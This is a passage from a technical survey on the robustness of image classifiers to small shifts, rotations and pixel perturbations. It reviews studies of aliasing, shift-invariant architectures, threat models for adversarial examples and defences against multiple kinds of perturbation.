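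*AutoFFS* (2026) uses the deformation itself to help plan facial feminisation surgery. It bends a patient's scan until a group of classifiers assigns it to the target class. One of its two smoothness penalties measures how sharply the displacement field curves, so a steady stretch adds nothing to that term, whereas stAdv's penalty is zero only for uniform shifts. The search concentrates on whichever classifier is furthest from predicting the target class, because a change that only exploits a weakness in a single network wouldn't help a surgeon.

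## 2018 to 2026: why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

The spatial attacks of 2017 and 2018 search for a movement that fools the network. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) instead applied a fixed one-pixel shift to each photograph and counted how often the network's top answer changed. Under the least favourable conditions, it changed for nearly 30% of the photographs.

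### Four ways to change a photograph by one pixel

Most ImageNet networks expect an image of 224 by 224 pixels, but photographs come in many sizes, so a tester has to decide how to fit one into the other. Azulay and Weiss used 1,000 random photographs, six trained networks and four procedures:

- Cut a random square out of the photograph, resize it to 224 by 224, and repeat with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
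- Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it somewhere on a black 224 by 224 background, and move it by one pixel.
- Do the same, but fill the background with a blend of nearby pixels instead of black.
- Leave the small picture where it is and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

The table shows how often the top answer changed under the first two procedures. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries, each with its own trained copies of the networks.

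| Network | Crop | Small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

These figures include changes from one wrong label to another, so not every case is an adversarial example. To check that the labels weren't just flipping between two almost equally likely options, Azulay and Weiss also measured the probability of the original top label. It changed by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, even though most photographs kept their label.

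The networks had never trained on tiny pictures in large black frames, which Azulay and Weiss call a natural criticism. They reply that a fully invariant classifier gives the same answer to any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. Their results show that the networks are not fully invariant.

The objection is partly right, because the networks are much steadier on familiar images. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time at sizes near 220 pixels and about 30% of the time near 100. For ordinary photographs, the crop figures are the better guide. Cropping also has a flaw, because it removes a little content at one edge and adds a little at the other. However, people cannot see the difference between the two images in any of the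 four procedures.

### What subsampling does to a shifted pattern

A convolutional filter's responses move with the image content, so their average over all positions stays the same. Azulay and Weiss point out that a convolutional network would therefore be fully invariant to shifts if it computed responses at every position and averaged them at the end. But most networks subsample to save computation, for example by keeping only every second position.

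Max-pooling in blocks of two does this. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example, shown here with a circular shift, in which the value that drops off the right end re-enters on the left:

| | Input | Largest value in each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Shifted by one | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

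This shift changes the pooled output because the pattern moves across the boundaries between blocks. The output no longer alternates, and its average doubles from 0.5 to 1. A two-step shift would line the pattern up with the blocks again and give the original output, shifted by one place.

The sampling theorem explains the failure. Recording a repeating pattern accurately requires at least two samples per cycle of its finest detail. With fewer samples, fine detail appears as a false, coarser pattern that depends on where the samples fall, an effect called aliasing. Repeated subsampling makes aliasing worse. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the final layers keep one position in 60 along each axis, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

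Subsampling is harmless if the discarded responses can be worked out from the ones that remain. Let r(x) be the response at position x and x_i the positions that the network keeps. Azulay and Weiss call a response shiftable if

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i),$$

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Adding up both sides over all x gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = K \sum_i r(x_i),$$

with a constant K. A shift doesn't change the sum on the left, so it cannot change the sum over the kept positions either.

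Suppose a filter responds to a dog's eye only when the eye is exactly in the centre of its view. If the network keeps the filter's output only at even positions, it detects an eye at position 10 and misses the same eye at position 11. A filter that also responds when the eye is slightly off-centre would detect it in both cases.

Azulay and Weiss tested this account in two ways. They trained classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of answers at the early layers, but more at deeper layers, which come after more subsampling. They also trained two small CIFAR-10 networks, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, but the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for pictures of sizes it had never seen. Removing subsampling takes too much computation for large photographs.

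### Photographers' bias

Training with random crops can teach a network to tolerate shifts of images like those in its training set without teaching it to tolerate shifts in general. Random cropping makes a photograph and its one-pixel-shifted copy equally likely to appear in training, so a network could in principle make up for its architecture by learning filters whose responses are smooth enough to survive subsampling. But it is only trained to classify shifted versions of the training images correctly, and those images are very similar. Almost every ImageNet picture of a Tibetan terrier, for example, is a close-up with the dog's face in the middle.

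To test this explanation, Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test photograph was by comparing its internal features with those of the ten most similar training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, such as one of a dog in the distance among other objects. All these tests used crops, as in training, so black frames cannot be the reason.

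More augmentation helps mainly on images like those it adds. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on shrunken pictures in black frames gave more stable predictions on such pictures, but Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that it had learned to ignore shifts in general. Engstrom and colleagues had found something similar with black and mirrored borders.

Kauderer-Abrams reached a seemingly different conclusion, that augmentation matters most and architecture is secondary. He placed MNIST digits in a 40 by 40 frame, shifted them by up to 10 pixels, and measured how much the network's output scores changed. The scores changed less for a network with one convolution layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, than for one with two convolution and two pooling layers, trained on centred digits.

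The two studies are compatible. Kauderer-Abrams tested networks on the same kind of shifts they were trained on, and Azulay and Weiss also find that augmentation works in that case. His main networks also ended in a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position, so even those without pooling had no built-in invariance. Subsampling allows a one-pixel shift to change the answer, and the training images largely determine which photographs are affected.

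### Blurring before subsampling

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Zhang splits max-pooling into separate steps. The network first takes the maximum at every position, then blurs the result, and only then discards every second value. In the earlier example, taking the maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. A blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ then leads to these outputs:

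| | After the blur | Values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Shifted by one | 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

The outputs still differ, but by at most 0.25 instead of 1, and both now average 0.75. Zhang found that blurring made ImageNet networks more consistent under shifts and, to his surprise, more accurate.

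In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and called blurring only a partial solution. Shifting a small embedded picture by one pixel still changed the answer about 15% of the time, rising to 20% for atypical crops. They blamed the nonlinear functions between the layers, which can create new fine detail after the blur has removed it.

Their example starts with a row of seven values, six 0s and a 1, and a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Subsampling by two leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 if the 1 is in the fourth place and 1, 6, 1, 0 if it is in the third. Both add up to 8, as expected in theory. But if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the first sum drops to 0 and the second to 6. Whether this happens in a real network depends on its learned weights, so blurring alone cannot guarantee invariance.

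### Letting the signal choose the grid

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) proposes adaptive polyphase sampling. Subsampling a row by two can keep either the even or the odd positions. An ordinary network always keeps the same set, while the adaptive method keeps whichever set has the larger lp norm.

In the unblurred example, one set is 0, 1, 0, 1, with an l2 norm of 1.41, and the other is 1, 1, 1, 1, with a norm of 2. Shifting the input swaps the two sets, but the method still picks 1, 1, 1, 1. The method doesn't need blurring to be invariant, although Chaman and Dokmanić recommend some because it improves accuracy.

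*Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that the output of this step always shifts when the input does, but not necessarily by the matching amount. This mismatch matters for networks whose output is an image, but a classifier can average over all positions at the end, so its answer stays exactly the same.

Invariance alone does not make a network useful, since a network that always outputs zero is also invariant. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) therefore replaces the fixed norm with a rule the network learns during training. According to figures collected by Shifman and Weiss, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small ResNet from 67.6% to 69.1%, with perfect consistency in both cases. However, the guarantee only covers circular shifts by whole pixels. A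 half-pixel shift creates new values by interpolation, so neither set of positions matches the original.

### Alias-Free ViT

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use an operation called attention to exchange information between them. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned a vision transformer to tolerate fractional shifts as well as whole-pixel ones.

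Their network reduces the image to patches in several small steps and filters out overly fine detail before each one. To address the weakness that Azulay and Weiss had found in blurring, it also interpolates its responses onto a finer grid before each nonlinear function outside the final classification stage. It then applies the function, filters out the new fine detail and returns to the coarser grid.

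Attention needed a change too. The standard kind compares every patch with every other, and Michaeli and Soudry instead use a kind that compares channels, the separate features computed at each position. If K and Q are two sets of channels, the comparison between channel i of one and channel j of the other is

$$\sum_n K_{ni}\,Q_{nj},$$

where n runs over all positions. When the image shifts, both channels shift together. The sum stays the same, for fractional shifts as well as whole ones, provided the channels contain no detail too fine for the grid.

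Michaeli and Soudry let an attacker choose the worst circular shift from a 13 by 13 grid, which covered up to 6 pixels each way in whole-pixel steps or up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps. They compared two sizes of an existing transformer, XCiT, with versions that use adaptive polyphase sampling and with their own alias-free versions. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Unaltered | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel grid shift |
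|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, ordinary | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Small, ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The worst shift lowers the accuracy of the ordinary networks by 11 to 20 percentage points and that of the alias-free ones by at most one. The ordinary networks do slightly better on the half-pixel grid, probably because its largest shift is half as long.

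The half-pixel test is also fairly easy for adaptive sampling. The method gives the same answer for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the attacker effectively has only four images to choose from, each shifted by a whole or half pixel horizontally and vertically. Michaeli and Soudry expect adaptive sampling to do worse against shifts by other fractions of a pixel.

Circular shifts do not occur in real photographs, so the researchers also tested crops at different offsets and small shifts with bilinear interpolation. The alias-free network lost some accuracy but stayed ahead of every other transformer in the comparison. The main drawback is training time, which rose from 69 to 487 hours for the Small network on the same eight processors.

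### Tolerance of shifts does not extend to rotation

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, published in April 2026, presents evidence from tests of VGG-16 networks that averaging over all positions helps with shifts but not with rotation. The averages replaced or supplemented the large layers at the end of the network. Across shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction, the ordinary network's accuracy was on average 9 points lower than on centred photographs. Averaging reduced this gap to 5 or 6 points in the two best variants.

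Some aliasing remained because averaging at the end cannot recover information that the pooling layers have already discarded. In a smaller test on MNIST, accuracy rose and fell regularly as the digit moved, peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling block's width.

When the photographs were rotated by up to 20 degrees, those two variants did no better than the ordinary network, which kept more than 62% accuracy and was among the most robust. Averaging does not make the filters turn with the image, so handling rotation by design requires a rotation-equivariant network, whose responses rotate as the image does.

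### Smooth averages, unstable answers

These findings are compatible with the smooth average loss that *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* reported for small shifts. Suppose a one-pixel shift raises the loss on one photograph from 0.2 to 3 and lowers it on another from 3 to 0.2. The predicted label may become wrong for the first photograph and right for the second, but the average loss stays at 1.6.

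The paper's attack searches for pixel changes that still fool a network when the image shifts, because such changes transfer better to other networks. Computing a separate gradient for every shift of up to 10 pixels in each direction would take 441 gradients per step. If the gradients are nearly the same at every shift, the attacker can compute just one and blur it. The paper says that convolutional networks are not truly shift-invariant, but this method needs them to be only approximately so.

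Blurring the gradient roughly doubled the average success rate of the fast gradient sign method against eight defended networks, from 12% to 25%, when the adversarial images were generated using Inception v3. The blurred gradient only has to point in a useful direction on average, so this result does not show that the networks are invariant to shifts.

### Large pretrained models

Shifman and Weiss tested whether a network trained on enough images learns to ignore small shifts. They used open-CLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, a large model trained without labels. To imitate a slight turn of the camera, they moved the crop one pixel within a larger photograph, so that one column of pixels disappeared and a new one entered on the other side.

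Their finding that a one-pixel shift affects about 40% of images does not mean that 40% of the labels change. For each photograph, Shifman and Weiss used the model's features to find the most similar of 1,300 images in the same category. They then checked whether the worst one-pixel shift led to a different match. Converted from robustness to failure rates, their results are:

| Model | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Closest match changes, worst shift |
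|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The match is a very sensitive test because, among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the original, and a tiny change in the features can reorder them. Shifman and Weiss defend the test because other programs often use the features directly, without the labels. For classification, the label columns are more relevant. The 5.5% for ResNet50 is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured with crops on the PyTorch version.

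Scale alone does not solve the problem, since open-CLIP's labels are no more stable than those of the much older ResNet50. AFC, an alias-free convolutional network that Michaeli and Soudry had developed with a colleague, does best in the table. It is guaranteed to be perfectly consistent under circular shifts, but not when content enters and leaves the frame.

### Choosing the same crop every time

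Shifman and Weiss propose a defence that needs no retraining. It scores every possible crop of a fixed size and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. If the image shifts by a pixel, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The score does not have to locate the object, and even a random filter works, as long as it always gives the same crop the same score.

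For an image n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the probability that an attacker can change the answer is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2,$$

assuming that the highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere. With 140-pixel crops in a 224-pixel image, there are 85 possible positions along each axis. All the one-pixel shifts together cover 87, of which 83 occur in every version. The winner is therefore among the shared crops with a probability of (83/87)², or 91%. In practice DINOv2 did better, because the network often gives the same answer to two different crops. The worst one-pixel shift changed the closest match for about 5% of images and the label for 1.2% to 1.3%.

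The guarantee weakens for larger shifts, falling to 75% at 3 pixels and 42% at 9, and it covers only whole-pixel shifts. Smaller crops strengthen it but give the network less of the image to work with, and a 140-pixel crop contains only 39% of the image's area.

The abstract reports a 1% loss of accuracy, but in the detailed results DINOv2 falls from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%. Two ConvNeXt networks, which use a modern convolutional design, lose about 5 points each. For circular shifts, the method can let crops wrap around the edges of the image, which makes it perfectly consistent. DINOv2's accuracy is then 83.9%, almost the same as without the defence.

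## 2018 to 2026: defining a small change, and resisting pixel and spatial changes together

Every attack described so far has a limit that its inventors chose, such as 8/255 per pixel value, 30 degrees of rotation or 3 pixels of movement. By 2018, some researchers doubted that real attackers would respect such limits. Others asked whether a network that withstands one kind of change can also withstand another.

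### Which attacker needs a tiny change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the security case for defences against small changes. They cited about 70 papers that present such defences as a way to make models more secure, and argued that most defence papers study "toy games" unrelated to any specific threat. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped invent the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote the paper.

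They call any input an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, however little it resembles an ordinary image. The useful questions are then who picks the starting image and what has to stay true of the result:

| Rule | Starting image | Condition on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Given to the attacker | A person cannot detect any change |
| Content-preserving change | Given to the attacker | The content is still clearly the same |
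| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It contains what the attacker needs, such as working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None |

Research on pixel attacks mostly assumes the first rule and uses an lp budget as a proxy for human perception. Gilmer and colleagues' clearest real case, which falls under the second rule, is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. The change can be obvious, because the viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with an odd crop or a wide border. Pirates already crop their streams or film a television screen.

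Cropping and re-filming move the picture, so piracy is a better reason to study spatial attacks than to study faint noise. It doesn't justify the particular limits in use, though, because a pirate could rotate the picture by 35 degrees instead of 30 if the audience would still watch it.

Cases where the attacker must avoid suspicion are harder to find. Gilmer and colleagues consider a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant, but they admit that the example assumes someone is in the room listening and the device does not confirm the command out loud.

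They also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train on them. For instance, training on random rotations helps against an attacker who applies a single random rotation. But if the attacker tries ten rotations and keeps the most damaging one, the choice depends on the model, so the defender cannot collect the same examples in advance.

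Gilmer and colleagues exempt from this criticism some earlier research on spam and malware, where the limits on the attacker have a practical justification. They also accept that small changes are worth studying for reasons other than security. Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019) quotes their closing advice that mistakes found by an optimising attacker "are still just errors" and worth removing if possible. They wanted researchers to present such work as an improvement to machine learning in general, and also to develop realistic models of attackers.

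### A contest without a budget

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed dropping the budget. In their contest, a model has to classify pictures as showing a bird or a bicycle, and the attacker may submit any picture, provided that every human judge agrees on what it shows. Brown and colleagues chose this task because people can reliably tell the two apart and existing models can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test images.

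The model may also abstain, as long as it answers correctly on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake on a valid picture breaks the defence. Attackers get the trained model and its code, so they can tailor their pictures to it. A defence that survives for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on it wins half of the total prize money.

A new defence also has to withstand every adversarial picture submitted before it. This stops a team from fixing the latest weakness by reintroducing an old one, but it gives defenders a growing list of specific cases to memorise.

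Letting a model abstain makes the goal more achievable than it sounds, but it changes what robustness means. A model could refuse to classify every picture that looks tilted and still win if it answered enough of the ordinary ones. Engstrom and colleagues would have counted each refusal as a failure, because their measure requires the correct label. Abstaining may be safe for a program that can ask a person for help, but it is less useful for a self-driving car in traffic.

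Before opening the contest, Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks: two pixel attacks that only need to query the model, and Engstrom and colleagues' attack, which rotates and shifts images. They expected some teams to pass by tailoring their defences to these three attacks, and included an example of such an "uninteresting" defence in the paper.

### What a fixed budget is good for

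The warm-up illustrates the main argument for fixed budgets. An unrestricted attacker can do everything a restricted one can, including changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. If those changes don't alter the true label, a network that fails the restricted test also fails the unrestricted one. Passing the restricted test proves much less about the unrestricted one, but few networks pass even the restricted test.

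A budget is also easy to enforce. A computer can instantly check that no pixel value has changed by more than 8/255, whereas the bird-or-bicycle contest needs several people to look at each picture and therefore allows a team only ten submissions a day. At that rate, one team would need almost three years to submit as many pictures as the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

Robust accuracies measured in 2018 and 2026 can be compared only if both use the same images, distance and budget. The contest gives only the date a defence broke, and that date depends partly on how many people tried and how much they cared about the prize.

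None of this resolves Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about security claims, because a precise, repeatable test can still measure something that no attacker needs to do. These points are a better reply to the suggestion that researchers should stop using pixel budgets, since the errors are real and the test finds them with little effort.

### Budgets for moved, recoloured and perceptually similar images

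Some researchers kept the idea of a budget but replaced the distance. In 2019, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed the Wasserstein distance in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. It treats brightness as a pile of sand at each pixel and measures the least work needed to turn one image into the other:

$$W(x,x') = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi(p,q)\,c(p,q),$$

where π(p, q) is the amount moved from pixel p to pixel q and c(p, q) is the distance between them. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and those arriving must add up to its value in x′. Both images are first scaled so that their brightness adds up to 1.

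Moving a white digit on a black background by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, and moving it by ten pixels gives 10, whereas the l2 distance soon stops growing. For the stripes in the first section, however, the Wasserstein distance has the same problem as l2 and l-infinity, because it puts the uniform grey square half as far from the original as the stripes shifted by one pixel. The shifted stripes are at a distance of 1 and the grey square is at 0.5, since only half of the brightness has to move to produce the square.

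Wong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3% with a budget of 0.1, and adversarial training raised it to 76%. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move a tenth of the brightness by one pixel, or the whole picture by a tenth of a pixel. Robustness at this budget is therefore little evidence of robustness to the 3-pixel shifts of Engstrom and colleagues, even though the distance covers shifts in principle.

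Laidlaw and Feizi's colour attack recolours the whole image with one function and limits how far that function may change each colour. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, which Laidlaw wrote with Singla and Feizi in 2020, instead limits the LPIPS distance, so the attacker may move or recolour parts of the image, or add noise, as long as a network's internal features stay similar. This comes closest to a single limit that allows every change people would overlook. But LPIPS is computed by a neural network, which may misjudge how similar two images look to people.

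### A toy problem where no classifier resists both

Treating a pixel budget as a minimum test can do harm, because training a network to pass it can make the network worse at other things. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues' l-infinity-trained network handled shifts far worse than the ordinary one. Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 paper, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describes a simple data distribution where such losses are unavoidable.

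Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature x₀ and many weak ones:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\,1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1), \quad i = 1,\dots,d, \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}.$$

𝒩 denotes a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. With α = 3 and d = 10,000, the strong feature is usually close to the label, and its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time. A weak feature has a mean of 0.03, and its sign matches only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features removes most of the noise, so the sign of the average also matches 99.9% of the time.

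An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label as reliably as it gave the right one before. The same budget barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that resists this attack has to rely on x₀.

For a spatial attack, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid like pixels. Because the weak features all have the same distribution, swapping them with each other doesn't help the attacker, who must instead move the strong feature, x₀, to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier that uses the value at x₀'s usual position then gets a weak feature instead.

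The classifier could check all 49 places, but the strong feature is hard to distinguish because its value is typically near 1 or −1, which is also ordinary for a weak feature. Suppose the classifier adds up all 49 values. The strong feature contributes about 1 in the right direction and the other 48 together about 1.4, while the noise has a typical size of nearly 7, so the sum gives the right label about 64% of the time. The l-infinity attacker can cancel the weak features' slight lean towards the label, which reduces this to about 56%. A more sophisticated rule can get somewhat more out of the strong feature, but this advantage also shrinks as N grows.

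The remaining option is to ignore those places and average the weak features elsewhere, which is exactly what the l-infinity attacker can reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for any classifier,

$$\frac{\text{error}_{\infty} + \text{error}_{\text{spatial}}}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where the last term becomes negligible when N is large. A classifier can do well against one attack and fail against the other, or do about as well as guessing against both.

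The proof depends on the strong feature having no recognisable shape, but a bicycle wheel in a photograph has a shape that people recognise wherever it is, despite both noise and tilting. The theorem therefore explains how a trade-off can arise even with unlimited training data and a perfect learning method, but it does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable for real images.

### Training against several attacks at once

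Tramèr and Boneh also tried two ways of training one network against several attacks. For each image, the first method runs every attack and trains on the result with the highest loss, while the second trains on all the results and averages their losses. If pixel noise gives a loss of 0.2 and a rotation gives 3, the first method trains only on the rotated image, and the second trains on both with an average loss of 1.6. Both methods run a separate attack for every kind of change, so training takes more computation with each kind added.

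On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, none of the jointly trained networks matched the networks trained for each attack separately. The combinations included l-infinity noise with rotations and shifts. The worst result involved only pixel attacks, with MNIST networks trained against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together reaching about 50% accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh traced that failure to gradient masking, so part of the drop in accuracy came from weak attacks during training and might be avoidable.

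In *Can we have it all?* (2020), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues studied the spatial side more closely. They too proved a trade-off in a simple statistical setting, then looked for one in real networks by gradually increasing each kind of training. Networks trained on larger rotations handled rotated images better but resisted pixel attacks less well, even when they had built-in rotation equivariance. Increasing the pixel budget in adversarial training improved resistance to pixel attacks but made networks worse at handling rotated images.

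This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two finished networks, because the losses grow along with the training that seems to cause them. However, the rotations and shifts are random, while the pixel changes are the worst an attack can find. The size of the loss could differ if an attacker searched for the worst rotation.

A network trained to resist one attack can fail against another without there being a trade-off between the two. MNIST networks trained on ADef's deformed digits were vulnerable to PGD, but ordinary networks are too, so the training may not have reduced their robustness. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, l-infinity training could hardly reduce spatial robustness because the ordinary network had almost none.

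Better training may reduce the conflict between resisting pixel changes and resisting spatial changes. Kamath and colleagues started training with small changes of both kinds and gradually made them harder, which improved both kinds of robustness together. They describe this as a step towards the best available compromise and do not claim to have removed the trade-off.

The other comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, in which Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks only on images altered within an LPIPS budget, then tested them against five other kinds of attack, including l-infinity noise, recolouring and the flow attack stAdv. Their accuracy was more than double that of the next best model when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks. The five attacks did not include large rotations, so the result is good evidence that one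 defence can work against both noise and small bends, but weaker evidence that it would work against a 30-degree rotation.

### Rotation-equivariant layers as a pixel defence

A network's design can also make it tolerant of rotation. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a design helps against pixel attacks without adversarial training. Their rotation-equivariant layers apply each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. A filter for vertical edges then also detects horizontal ones, and when the image rotates by 90 degrees, the four response maps rotate and change places. The layers don't guarantee this for a 30-degree rotation, which falls between the four orientations.

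On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues compared a ten-layer network made entirely of these layers with an ordinary network trained on PGD images. The accuracy under PGD was:

| l-infinity budget | Equivariant, no adversarial training | Ordinary, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| 0.02 | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| 0.03 | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 37.8% | 42.1% |

A budget of 0.03 is just under 8/255, at which the ordinary network in RobustBench's table has 0.00% robust accuracy. If the 52.4% accuracy held under stronger attacks, changing the layers would achieve nearly as much as adversarial training with much less effort.

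The theory gives little reason to expect such a large effect. Let g be the gap between the scores of the correct label and a rival label, and let L be the steepest slope of that gap nearby. The network cannot switch to the rival label unless the image changes by at least g/L, the safe distance. Wang and colleagues show that rotating the image by a quarter turn changes neither g nor L in an equivariant network. With a gap of 2 and a slope of 40, the safe distance is 0.05 in all four orientations. An image with a safe distance of 0.001 would be equally fragile in all four.

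They also argue that equivariance smooths the network's response to changes that amount to a rotation, but doesn't constrain its response to other changes. Almost no pixel noise amounts to a rotation. With only four allowed orientations, there isn't even a slight rotation that the smoothing could apply to. They describe their robustness bounds as certified, but they used CLEVER, which only estimates the slope L and so doesn't prove the bounds.

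Other results in the same paper are much worse. Wang and colleagues also tested networks with equivariance only in an early layer, attacking images that already had noise, blur or other damage. At a budget of 0.03, the best of these networks averaged 0.81% accuracy, compared with 0.38% for the ordinary network. Adding a branch for changes of scale, which had helped on undamaged images, reduced the average to 0.00%.

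PGD computes its gradients through the equivariant layers, so in that sense the attacker knows the defence. But defensive distillation also looked strong until someone used an attack that did not depend on its misleading gradients. Wang and colleagues report only PGD and the fast gradient sign method, without AutoAttack, whose query-based component could reveal such a problem. They also do not test the network against an attacker who rotates the image. They list the small datasets and the use of common lp attacks among their limitations.

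Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026), in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, show how an equivariant model can remain fragile. Their classifier samples an image's pixel values at equal angles on a series of rings and encodes them in the state of a quantum system. Rotating the image by one step moves every value to the next place on its ring, and the model's design keeps the answer the same.

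The model can therefore use only quantities that such rotations leave unchanged, including the average brightness of each ring. But an attacker who raises every value on a ring by 0.03 also raises the average by 0.03, whichever way the image is turned. Krumtünger and colleagues found that the model often relied on these averages, and that pixel attacks made on conventional networks, without access to the quantum model, could exploit this. When they suppressed the part of the model that carried the averages, it resisted the attacks substantially better. The averages mattered more on some datasets than on others.

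### Averaging the features of shifted copies

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, use small shifts to weaken pixel noise in a network that has already been trained. Their method has four steps:

1. Make a copy of the image for every whole-pixel shift of up to d pixels in each direction, which gives (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 for d = 3.
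2. Run each copy through the network up to a chosen layer and keep the resulting map of features.
3. Shift each map back so that all of them line up with the original image.
4. Average the maps and pass the result through the rest of the network.

Engstrom and colleagues had also classified moved copies of an image, but they combined only the final labels. Lining up the feature maps before combining them preserves the position of each feature, so the method also works for tasks such as estimating the distance to every point in a scene.

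The method relies on the attacker's noise having a different effect on each copy. If the effects on N copies were equally large and unrelated, averaging would shrink the typical effect by a factor of √N, or 7 for 49 copies. In practice they are related. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the average has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

times the effect on one copy. Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 at different layers of a vision transformer. For 49 copies, the formula then gives 33% to 65% of the original effect, far more than the 14% for unrelated effects but still a useful reduction.

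They tested attackers who know the defence and can compute gradients through all the shifted copies. The table gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | No averaging | Averaging, attacker unaware | Averaging, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | 56.2% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.4% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
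| Carlini-Wagner | 47.4% | 55.5% | 52.7% |
| Worst of these attacks for each image | 45.9% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.1% | 49.8% | not reported |

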